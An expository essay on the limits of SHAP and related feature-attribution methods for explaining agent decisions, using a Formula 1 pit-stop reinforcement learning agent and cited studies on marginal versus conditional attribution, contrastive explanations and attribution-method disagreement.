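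The words "actual rewards" suggest the other reading, that they compared the total with the reward the car later earned. In that case the figure mostly measures how well the network forecasts. That matters because there is little point in explaining a bad forecast, but a forecast can be accurate even if the individual bars under it are wrong. Under either reading, the check doesn't test the height of any individual bar or whether the features with tall bars affect the choice.

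The 5% figure also understates the relative error, because it compares 124 with 2,500, the reward for a win. This car averages about fifth place, which is worth only about 620 from lap 10, and 124 is 20% of that. The decision depends on the margin between the actions' values, which may be smaller still (it is 50 in the invented example). An error in one value could reverse the choice, whereas an equal increase in all four would leave it unchanged, and an average over time steps doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

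If the plot explains the value of staying out, both of its tall bars have ordinary explanations that have little to do with tyres. A car close behind the one ahead on lap 10 will probably finish higher than a car far behind it, whatever it does about tyres on that lap. Discounting alone could produce a sizeable bar for the lap number. Fifth place is worth about 755 from lap 29, halfway through the race, so a network with accurate forecasts would put all four action values about 130 points lower on lap 10 than on lap 29 for the same expected finish. The lap number would then shift every action value equally, as the gap does in the invented example.

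RSRL's choice may still depend on the gap ahead. In Thomas and colleagues' decision tree, the path to "no pit" for lap 10 includes a test of whether that gap is more than 4.56 seconds. This is some indirect evidence about RSRL's behaviour, since the tree only imitates RSRL. The importance plot adds little to this evidence unless the output it explains was closer to the decision.

The same confusion is common elsewhere. Beechey and colleagues cite several studies that applied SHAP to an agent's value function, and warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for reinforcement learning, applies SHAP to the action value of one fixed action and presents the resulting heat maps as "transparent decision-making".

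Applying SHAP directly to the chosen action can cause a different problem, because SHAP averages the action codes. Suppose a program codes staying out as 0 and pitting for soft, medium and hard tyres as 1, 2 and 3. If the agent stays out for half of the values substituted for a hidden feature and pits for mediums for the other half, the average is 1, which is the code for softs. Applying SHAP to each action's probability instead avoids this.

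### Attributing the comparison

The obvious remedy is to explain the comparison itself. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, takes its account of such explanations from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People who ask why a building caught fire usually mean why it did when the others nearby did not. Oxygen doesn't answer this, because the other buildings had oxygen too. A good answer has to cite a difference between what happened (the fact) and what might have happened instead (the foil). In the invented race, the gap is common to the fact and the foil, so it can't explain why one happened rather than the other.

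For action values, linearity reduces this to subtracting one set of bars from the other, as in the last row of the table. This requires both sets of bars, with their signs and the same background. Two plots of absolute sizes aren't enough, because a feature with a bar of +300 for one action and −300 for another would look the same in both, although it moves the comparison by 600.

The background also affects whether the lap's bar explains a change of decision. With lap 20 as the background, the agent would have pitted, so the lap's −100 accounts for such a change. With lap 12 as the background, the agent would have stayed out in both cases, and the lap's bar would have been −20, reflecting a stronger preference for staying out.

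The alternative is to attribute the probability of the action, which is Beechey and colleagues' behaviour target. When RSRL has a complete observation, that probability is always 1 or 0. In the invented example, the probability of staying out is 0 at the background. It stays at 0 when only the gap changes to its current value, and becomes 1 when the lap changes to its current value. The lap therefore gets an attribution of 1 and the gap gets 0, so the equal shift no longer affects the attributions. This method also covers all the alternative actions at once.

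Using an agent's ordinary behaviour as the background works less well when the agent nearly always does the same thing. In the 100 simulated races that Thomas and colleagues used to test their decision tree, RSRL stayed out on 4,780 of 5,122 laps, or 93%. If its ordinary laps were the background, the probability of staying out with no features known would already be about 0.93. The bars for staying out on lap 10 would then add up to only about 0.07, even if the features clearly determined that decision. The laps on which RSRL pits would again be a better background.

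Puri and colleagues use a smoother probability, which they get by passing the action values through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into probabilities and gives larger numbers a larger share. Then they remove one feature and measure how far the probability of the chosen action falls. White's queen no longer counts as important, because removing it lowers all the values together. But a softmax depends on the absolute size of the differences between values. In the invented race, moving from lap 10 to lap 14 cuts the advantage of staying out from 50 to 10, yet the probability of staying out remains above 0.9999. Dividing all the values by a constant first would fix that, but the bars would then depend on the constant.

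Puri and colleagues' method also gives a feature a lower score if removing it changes how the other actions compare with one another. In the chess position, removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so they treat the pawn as irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. This is debatable, because the pawn might explain why Stockfish didn't play the other bishop move.

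Puri and colleagues tested the highlights on forty chess players, who tried to solve fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% with no highlights and 72% with highlights from the new method. With highlights based only on the change in the chosen move's value, they solved 25%. Puri and colleagues write in the paper's text that these maps were marginally better than none, which contradicts the percentages. The study measured whether highlights help people find a good move, not whether Stockfish depends on the highlighted pieces.

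### Which alternative

A comparison needs a second action, and the answer can depend on which one is chosen. RSRL has three alternatives to staying out, so there are three differences to explain, and a feature such as the availability of hard tyres could matter to only one of them. A strategist may also have in mind an alternative that isn't among the outputs. For example, she may want to know why the car shouldn't stop on lap 14, but RSRL's network only compares actions for the current lap.

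Explanations often compare the chosen action with the runner-up. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time, and attributes the margin between the chosen stop and the best feasible alternative. Depending on the network, 14% to 26% of steps had no feasible alternative, so no comparison was possible. Networks of the same design trained from different random starting points agreed on the best alternative only about half the time. Many choices were close, so small differences between networks could change which option came second. An explanation of why one stop beat the runner-up may therefore not apply after the same system is retrained.

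The action taken can also be compared with the one that would have been right. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They attribute the difference in score between a wrong token and a correct one, so that computation common to both cancels out. They accepted a pair only if the model had clearly preferred the wrong token and substituting the correct one also corrected the output that followed. They found such pairs for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that the method is informative for some failures but "not universally applicable".

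The alternative can also come from the auditor's question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) considers agents built on language models, such as a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. An auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. Both questions are about the same action, but their answers are in different parts of the conversation. Liu and colleagues compare the action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about, for example one that proceeds without committing to that reservation number, and then rank the earlier steps of the conversation.

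To test whether the ranking depends on the question, Liu and colleagues kept the action fixed and swapped in a different valid question. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct step always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The score for the original question's correct step fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the new question's correct step scored 0.70. So the same action can have different importance rankings, each suited to its own question, and readers must supply the question themselves if a plot doesn't state it. The rankings come from small separate models without access to the agent that acted, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model".

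Contrastive explanations may not be easier for people to use, either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which participants often preferred complete explanations of an agent's policy to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were reasonably sized. For RSRL, a complete set of action-value bars would show fourteen features for each of four actions, or 56 signed numbers per lap. That may be too many for a strategist with about a minute and a half before the next decision, but an engineer reviewing the race afterwards could calculate any of the comparisons from them.

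## When a high bar does not mean the agent uses the feature

Even if a plot explains the right output, such as the probability that an agent pits on this lap, a tall bar does not show that the agent uses the feature unless hiding the feature from the calculation has the same effect as changing its value. These effects often differ when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in a race.

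To define causal use exactly, write s for the agent's observation, $s_i$ for one feature and $s_{-i}$ for all the others. The policy π makes causal use of feature i in situation s if there is some other value $s_i'$ for which

$$\pi(s_i', s_{-i}) \neq \pi(s_i, s_{-i})$$

The claim that an agent uses a feature is about the numbers that go into the network. If a timing feed misreports the gap to the car ahead, the input changes even though the actual gap has not. The claim is also about one situation, so an agent can use the safety car's status on lap 30 but not on lap 10.

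### Two features that always change together

Suppose a policy advises a pit stop from lap 15 onwards and uses only the lap number to decide, although tyre age is also an input. The data cover laps 1 to 28 of cars still on their first tyres, which were new at the start, so tyre age always equals the lap number. The probability that the policy advises a stop is 0 on lap 10 and averages 0.5 across the data, because half of the laps come before lap 15.

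There are two common ways to fill in a feature that the calculation treats as unknown. Conditional attribution draws values only from laps that match the known features, while marginal attribution draws them from all laps.

| What is known on lap 10 | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lap number only | 0 | 0 |
| Tyre age only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Attribution of lap number** | −0.25 | −0.5 |
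| **Attribution of tyre age** | −0.25 | 0 |

The conditional and marginal calculations give different coalition values only when tyre age alone is known. In these data, tyres are ten laps old only on lap 10, so under the conditional calculation the policy doesn't advise a stop. The marginal calculation combines a tyre age of 10 with every lap from 1 to 28, and the policy advises a stop on half of those laps.

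So conditional attribution gives tyre age as much credit as the lap number, although the policy makes no causal use of tyre age. A second policy that advised a stop once the tyres were 15 laps old would have exactly the same conditional bars. The two policies separate as soon as a car has stopped. On lap 20, with five-lap-old tyres, the second policy says to stay out, while the first advises another stop and repeats the advice every lap after that. (The Japan-only version of RSRL stopped on consecutive laps in Abu Dhabi, though nobody has shown that this was the reason.)

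RSRL has no input for tyre age, but it receives the time lost per lap to tyre wear, which tends to grow with the lap number until the first stop. The same kind of credit sharing split credit equally between direction and distance in the road-sign example, where Beechey and colleagues used conditional values.

### The case for marginal attribution

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simple model with two binary inputs that are always equal. The model outputs the first input, $x_1$, and ignores the second, $x_2$. When both inputs are 1, conditional attribution still gives 0.25 to each, while marginal attribution gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

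The nonzero bar for $x_2$ doesn't break the nullity axiom, because the axiom concerns coalition values, and knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output by revealing $x_1$. But people who read a plot usually want to know whether the model depends on the feature, and the conditional bar is misleading about that.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Only those numbers cause the output. Setting one of them by hand leaves the others with their usual distribution, just as forcing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather. Marginal attribution averages over that usual distribution. They think Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP was wrong, but that their simplifying assumption of independence gave the right calculation. They therefore consider it a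 mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version better.

They also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal attributions were closer to the correct values than conditional ones. This result adds little to the argument because they defined the correct value as the one that marginal attribution always gives for a linear model, so conditional attributions could hardly have been closer.

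*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients, that used only three of the ten available features. Conditional attribution also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who had required a model to ignore a feature could wrongly conclude from such a plot that the model used it.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe another problem, which arises when measurements rarely repeat. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, then blood pressure alone identifies the patient, as does any other feature with a unique value. Whichever of these features is added first gets all the credit, so on average they all get the same amount. Treating patients with similar values as matching avoided this, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be. Gaps recorded to the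 thousandth of a second would cause the same problem in race data.

The version they prefer replaces unknown features with the values from one reference input, regardless of the known features. TimeSHAP does essentially this when its background is a single average sequence, so it belongs on the marginal side of the dispute. If Thomas and colleagues used it in the standard way, then, apart from sampling error, RSRL's bar for Gap Ahead means that the output TimeSHAP explained responded to the gap in at least some of the inputs the method tried, so the bar can't be due only to a correlation with another feature that the network uses.

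### The trouble with impossible laps

Some of those inputs may describe races that can't happen. A car's gap to the leader is never smaller than its gap to the car ahead, and for a car in second place the two are equal. But a calculation that takes one gap from the current lap and the other from the background can produce a car that is 12 seconds behind the car ahead and 5 seconds behind the leader. RSRL's training included no such laps, so it did nothing to make the output for them sensible. That output still goes into the average and affects the bars.

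Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal attribution. (The data manifold is roughly the set of inputs that could really occur.) They tested marginal and conditional attribution on artificial data with 20 features. In an ordinary example, all 20 are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five are readings of the opposite value. They trained detectors that found every outlier, then checked whether the five odd features had the five tallest bars. Marginal attribution failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional attribution failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes features from different examples, so it combined readings of 0 with readings of 1 and created new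 outliers.

In their other main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its overall marginal attribution for sex dropped to zero, while its conditional attributions stayed similar to the old network's. They conclude that marginal attribution can hide a bias, because two models that behave the same on real people should have the same explanation.

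A defender of marginal attribution can accept these results and draw the opposite conclusion. If the new network gets the information about sex from other features, it doesn't make causal use of the input for sex, and a bar of zero is right. Whether it treats men and women differently is a separate question, which an auditor could check by comparing its predictions for the two groups. Because conditional attribution must give the same explanation to models that behave the same on the data, it also can't distinguish the lap-number policy from the tyre-age policy. And impossible combinations do reach deployed systems. If one timing channel fails while the others keep working, the network receives the kind of mixed-up lap that the marginal calculation constructs.

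Beechey and colleagues have two objections that apply to agents in particular. An agent's policy isn't defined for observations that match no state of its environment, so they regard changes in its behaviour on such observations as uninterpretable. They also doubt that guaranteeing zero importance for unused features is worth much, since neural networks tend to use every input a little. They seem right about exact zeros, but conditional attribution can still give a large bar to a feature the network barely uses if that feature is closely correlated with an important one.

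The most serious evidence against marginal attribution is that it can miss causal use on real inputs, which it is designed to detect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites models that Slack and colleagues built to discriminate on a protected feature whenever the input was realistic, and to behave differently on the artificial mixtures that Kernel SHAP uses. The resulting plots made the models look fair. Nobody sabotaged RSRL, but if its network behaves erratically on impossible laps, that could distort its plot by accident.

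### Attempts at a settlement

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". They object to the conditional version partly because its bars depend on which features count as separate. Suppose the pit-stop example also had an input for the number of laps remaining. It would carry the same information as the lap number and tyre age, so the three would share the credit and the lap number's bar would shrink from −0.25 to about −0.17, even though the policy was the same. A less important feature that wasn't duplicated could then move up the ranking.

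One example against the marginal version is a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third at random almost always breaks this relation, and the model has learned nothing about such inputs. Engineers often add ratios, differences and running totals to a model's inputs, and each one creates more ways for the calculation to include impossible cases.

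Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the strengths of marginal and conditional attribution. They criticise conditional attribution for depending too much on the distribution of the data. Their method, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only on realistic inputs, and they report that this makes it robust to the model's behaviour elsewhere. But restricting the inputs this way could not separate lap number from tyre age in the example, because the two never differ on realistic laps. That would require new data, such as laps from after the first stop.

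Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional attributions should depend on what the user wants to know. In one test, they trained a model to predict defaults on Lending Club loans. They then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, in order of attribution, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal attributions. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the marginal attributions, which are true to the model.

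The question in their other test was about biology. They took real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to informative genes that were absent from the model. This makes it useful to a biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory.

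Chen and colleagues write that being true to the model is best for most explanations of AI systems. This must be right for the question of causal use. But their loan model was a logistic regression, which responds to each feature in the same way (on the log-odds scale) whatever the other features are, so impossible combinations of features can't make it behave erratically. Their test therefore doesn't show how well a marginal ranking would do for a deep network such as RSRL's.

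Researchers haven't settled on one version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as standard and sets marginal ones aside. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

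A high conditional bar doesn't show that a feature causally affects the agent's action, since a feature can have one just by being informative. A high marginal bar is better evidence, but the agent may have responded to the feature only on laps that can't happen. For RSRL on lap 10, a direct test is to change the gap to other values that are possible given the lap's other features and see whether the action changes.

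### A feature that decides the output and has no bar

A feature that matters can also get a short bar, even when the features are independent and every input is possible. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

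These results concern exact Shapley values, so more computing wouldn't help. An invented model with two yes/no features shows how this happens. It estimates how many places a car would gain by stopping now.

| Safety car | Car behind | Estimated places gained |
|---|---|---|
| Out | Close | 1 |
| Out | Far | 1 |
| Not out | Close | 0 |
| Not out | Far | 4 |

All four situations are equally likely, so the average output is 1.5. The safety car is now out and the car behind is close, so the output is 1. It would stay at 1 if the car behind dropped back, because the output is always 1 when the safety car is out. If the safety car went in instead, the output would fall to 0.

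Each feature's attribution is the average of its effects on the expected output when it is learned first and when it is learned second. With neither feature known, the expected output is 1.5. Learning first that the safety car is out lowers it to 1. If the car behind is already known to be close, the expected output is 0.5, and learning about the safety car raises it to 1. The safety car's effects are therefore −0.5 and +0.5, which average to zero. Learning that the car behind is close lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5 if it comes first and does nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is −0.5. The plot therefore shows a bar only for the position of the car behind, which makes no difference to the output on this lap.

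Marginal and conditional attribution agree here because the features are independent. The example is also consistent with the guarantee that marginal attribution gives unused features zero. The model does use the position of the car behind, but only when there is no safety car. The background average includes laps without a safety car, so the bar reflects the feature's effect on those laps.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for yes/no functions with any number of variables. Both papers warn that such rankings will mislead people who use them to make decisions.

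One possible reply is that Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between the output and its average, not to identify what guarantees an output. In this example, a car close behind does lower the estimate on average. Janzing and colleagues give a similar reply to a different complaint, that a model can treat two features identically and still give them different attributions. They see no problem, since the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but anyone who makes it concedes that a strategist should not use the bars to work out what would happen if the safety car went in.

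Comparing the lap with one background case at a time recovers some of the information lost in the average. Compared with a case with no safety car and a close car behind, the safety car's attribution is +1 and the other car's is 0, which matches the causal facts. Compared with a case with no safety car and a distant car behind, the safety car's attribution is −1 and the other car's is −2. The safety car's +1 and −1 cancel in the average. In the second comparison, however, the attribution of the car behind is still larger in magnitude than the safety car's, so using a single reference case solves the problem only if that case is suitable.

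It's harder to say how often this happens in practice. The proofs show that such functions exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions have the problem to future research. A model whose features all have steady, separate effects won't have it. Racing models are unlikely to meet that condition, because a safety car changes how much time a pit stop loses, and so changes how much nearly everything else matters.

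### When the agent uses the wrong thing

Even a correct finding of causal use does not show whether the feature is a good basis for the action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explored this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). An imitation learner copies an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from rewards. Suppose the recordings of a human driver include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can copy the driver by braking when the light is on, and may never learn to brake for pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until something else applies the brakes, so the network cannot use it to decide when to start braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has less information but has to learn to brake from what is happening on the road.

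The brake light was an illustration; the experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. Some imitators received an extra input showing the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action is a good guide to the next one. The imitators that had it predicted the expert's choices well on recordings they hadn't seen, but scored worse than the others when they played the games or performed the tasks themselves. To fix this, the researchers trained a network that could work with many subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the network play and checking its score.

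Later work found the same problem in more realistic driving. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that imitators often failed to start moving again after stopping at a traffic light. In the recordings, a stationary car usually stays stationary the next moment, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from the network's internal representation while keeping the rest.

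For the driver with the dashboard, a marginal plot would probably show a tall bar for the brake light, and it would be right that the driver relies on the light. The danger is that this reliance looks sensible, since brake lights are related to braking. A racing team could have the same problem if it trained an agent to imitate its strategists' past decisions and included an input for whether the pit crew was ready. The bar for this input would look reasonable to anyone who knew racing. But the crew gets ready because a strategist has called the car in, so the agent might never make a pit stop in its first race without a strategist.

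An importance plot can help find a bad dependence if the reader asks what causes the feature as well as whether it is connected with the action. For example, TimeSHAP's attribution for the client's age pointed to a real fault in the bank's fraud model. But it is easier to be suspicious of a bar for age than of a bar for a brake light.

RSRL is less likely to make this mistake because it learned from the results of its own decisions. An agent that waited for the crew would have lost places during training. But training corrects an agent's reliance on a feature only if that reliance hurts its results on the training tracks, and the failures in Abu Dhabi and Mexico show how badly it can do on other tracks.

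### Influence that passes through another feature

The policy uses the brake light, even though the brake light doesn't cause the need to brake. The reverse can also happen. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, study a simulated car that must reach an endpoint as quickly as possible and stop there. Its inputs are its speed, its distance from the start and its distance to the end. The best policy is to accelerate as hard as possible until the remaining distance falls to a critical value, and then brake as hard as possible. The action therefore depends only on the distance to the end.

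A direct saliency method changes one input slightly, keeps the others fixed and measures the effect on the action. That effect is always zero for the distance from the start. Wang and colleagues instead fit a causal model in which a change in the distance from the start also changes the distance to the end. By their measure, both distances have the same peak importance, 0.502, around when the car begins to brake.

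Both results are correct, but they measure different things. If a fault corrupts only the reading for the distance from the start, the car will drive exactly as before, so the policy does not causally use that input. If someone physically moves the car ten metres forward, both distances change and the car brakes sooner. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between an object's true features and the numbers in the network applies here. The car's position affects its action, but not through the input for the distance from the start.

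Wang and colleagues argue that leaving out such links can produce invalid states, the same objection made to marginal attribution. Their solution requires someone to supply the causal graph, or at least its arrows. In the car example, the two distances always add up to the length of the route, and they draw the arrow from the distance travelled to the distance remaining. If the arrow were reversed, changing the distance travelled would not change the distance remaining, and the importance of the distance travelled would return to zero. The right direction can't be determined from the data, because either distance can be calculated exactly from the other.

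In the crop-irrigation example, the method assigns importance to rainfall, which isn't among the policy's inputs. That is reasonable when a farmer asks why the system is watering less this week, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sensors the system needs.

Kumar and colleagues discuss another way to include causal knowledge, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. It counts only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects, so a feature that completely determines another gets all the credit the two would have shared. If we treat the passing laps as the cause of the tyres' age, applying this method to the pit-stop example with conditional values would give −0.5 to the lap number and 0 to tyre age. This happens to be right for the lap-number policy, but the method would give the same values for the policy that uses only tyre age, because the two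 policies behave identically in the data.

### Attribution against intervention inside a network

Researchers can compare attribution with intervention directly when they can change one part of a system and measure the result. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. The comparison ranks components inside the networks rather than input features, so it tests the general inference from attribution to causal importance, not the accuracy of SHAP plots.

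Each network has 32 layers with two components per layer, and its score is the sum of contributions from these 64 components, the initial word representations and a constant. A component's attribution is its contribution to that sum. To measure a component's causal effect, Nadaf ran the network on the better of two answers, but replaced the component's activity with its activity on the worse answer. The resulting change in the score is the patching effect.

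Attribution was a poor guide to causal importance in both networks. The rank correlation between the components' attributions and their causal effects, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged −0.256 for one network and −0.027 for the other. In the first network, components with larger attributions tended to have slightly smaller causal effects. The correlation was most negative for helpfulness, at −0.445. The three components with the largest attributions for helpfulness were in the last three layers and had almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects were in the first two layers.

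Nadaf used a single pair of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), so the exact figures could easily change with other examples. The correlations for individual qualities ranged from −0.445 to +0.125, and only three of the six were statistically distinguishable from zero, all of them negative. These results show that a ranking by attribution can be useless as a guide to causal effects, but they don't establish how often this happens.

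Attribution and patching disagree partly because they measure different things. A component in the first layer adds little to the score directly, but everything after it depends on its output. Patching includes that indirect influence, while attribution leaves it out, just as direct saliency leaves out the car's position. The last layers add a lot to the score, but Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate when one of them changes. An agent with several correlated inputs might compensate in the same way. If RSRL could estimate traffic about as well from its position and lap times as from Gap Ahead, then Gap Ahead could contribute a lot to an action value even if changing it made little difference to the decision.

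## How far the ranking depends on the method

RSRL's plot shows how one method ranked the inputs of one network. Using another attribution method, rerunning the same method with a different random sample, or retraining the agent might change the order of the bars. Someone with an interest in the result could also deliberately produce the order they wanted. So "the most important feature" may not be a stable fact about the agent.

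### Six methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Differences in the numbers didn't bother them, because the methods use different scales.

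The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Three of the methods were KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. The other three were Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad and LIME. Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input and uses the linear model's weights as attributions.

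One dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes. The model's task is to reproduce the high or low risk score that COMPAS, a commercial program, gave each defendant. When six methods were applied to a neural network on this task, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Sampling error can't be the reason, because KernelSHAP could use all 128 coalitions of the seven features, and Krishna and colleagues ran the other sampling methods until more samples made little difference.

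Agreement between the methods varied widely for text and images. When a network sorted news stories by topic, LIME's word rankings correlated with those of the other methods at about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. For photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels.

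Much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. On the COMPAS data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient disagreed strongly with the latter two. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is near the current input. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients also take account of how far the input is from a reference. The resulting rankings can differ even for a model as simple as 2a + b. At a = 1 and b = 5, the gradients are 2 and 1, so a ranks first, while Gradient×Input gives 2 and 5, so b ranks first. Both rankings are correct, so this example has no single true explanation. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because the true explanation gets harder to find, but that does not account for the disagreement here.

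They also asked 25 people from universities and industry which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. For about a third of their reasons, participants cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and for another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor way to check an agent, because a strategist who expects RSRL to rely on data about the car ahead would keep the plot that shows this and discard one that shows the agent relying on something odd.

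### When reading the bars is no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't be relied on to show how a model responds to a feature.

Their question is how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value and the others stay fixed. A user might want to know whether a slightly larger gap would raise the output, lower it or leave it alone. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

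- It is complete, which is their word for efficiency.
- It is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the background sometimes takes nearby values outside the range in question. Finally, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

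Suppose the user must decide between two hypotheses, such as "a larger gap raises the output" and "a larger gap lowers it", from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true. Each is the figure for the worst model in the class. For any rule the user could adopt,

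$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

Two invented models with the gap as their only input show why. The current gap is 2 seconds, and the background gap is always 8 seconds. Both models output 900 at 2 seconds and 600 at 8 seconds. The first model's output falls steadily between those points, while the second's rises to 950 at 3 seconds before falling. A complete method has to give the gap +300 in both cases to account for the difference between 900 and 600. Yet a slightly larger gap would lower the first model's output and raise the second's. The same construction works with more inputs, because the class includes models that ignore all but the gap. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

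This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that SHAP does badly on the networks people train in practice. To test such networks, the researchers trained ten from different random starting points on each of eight datasets. They moved features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether raising or lowering a feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these outcomes about as well as guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

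SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem is about what users can't infer from them as a result. Other papers have misreported this. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take the theorem to mean that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes, or to linear models, whose attributions show their behaviour exactly. A bar can still measure a contribution relative to the background.

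It also leaves the direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than some rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n randomly chosen values, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm, and it detects the change with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

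If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a 92% chance. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, so the direct approach needs far more computation for every combination of inputs than for one gap.

### Three explanations of lap 10

RSRL is a small example of how explanations of the same agent can lead to different conclusions. Besides the plot, Thomas and colleagues used a surrogate decision tree, which imitates RSRL through yes/no tests, and a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would have led to a stop for soft tyres.

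| Explanation | Gap ahead | Gap behind | Progress through the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance plot | "dominant" | not mentioned in the discussion | "most influential" |
| Tree's path to "no pit" | one test of eleven | four tests of eleven | one test of eleven |
| Counterfactual for softs | no change | no change | 4.503 more laps |

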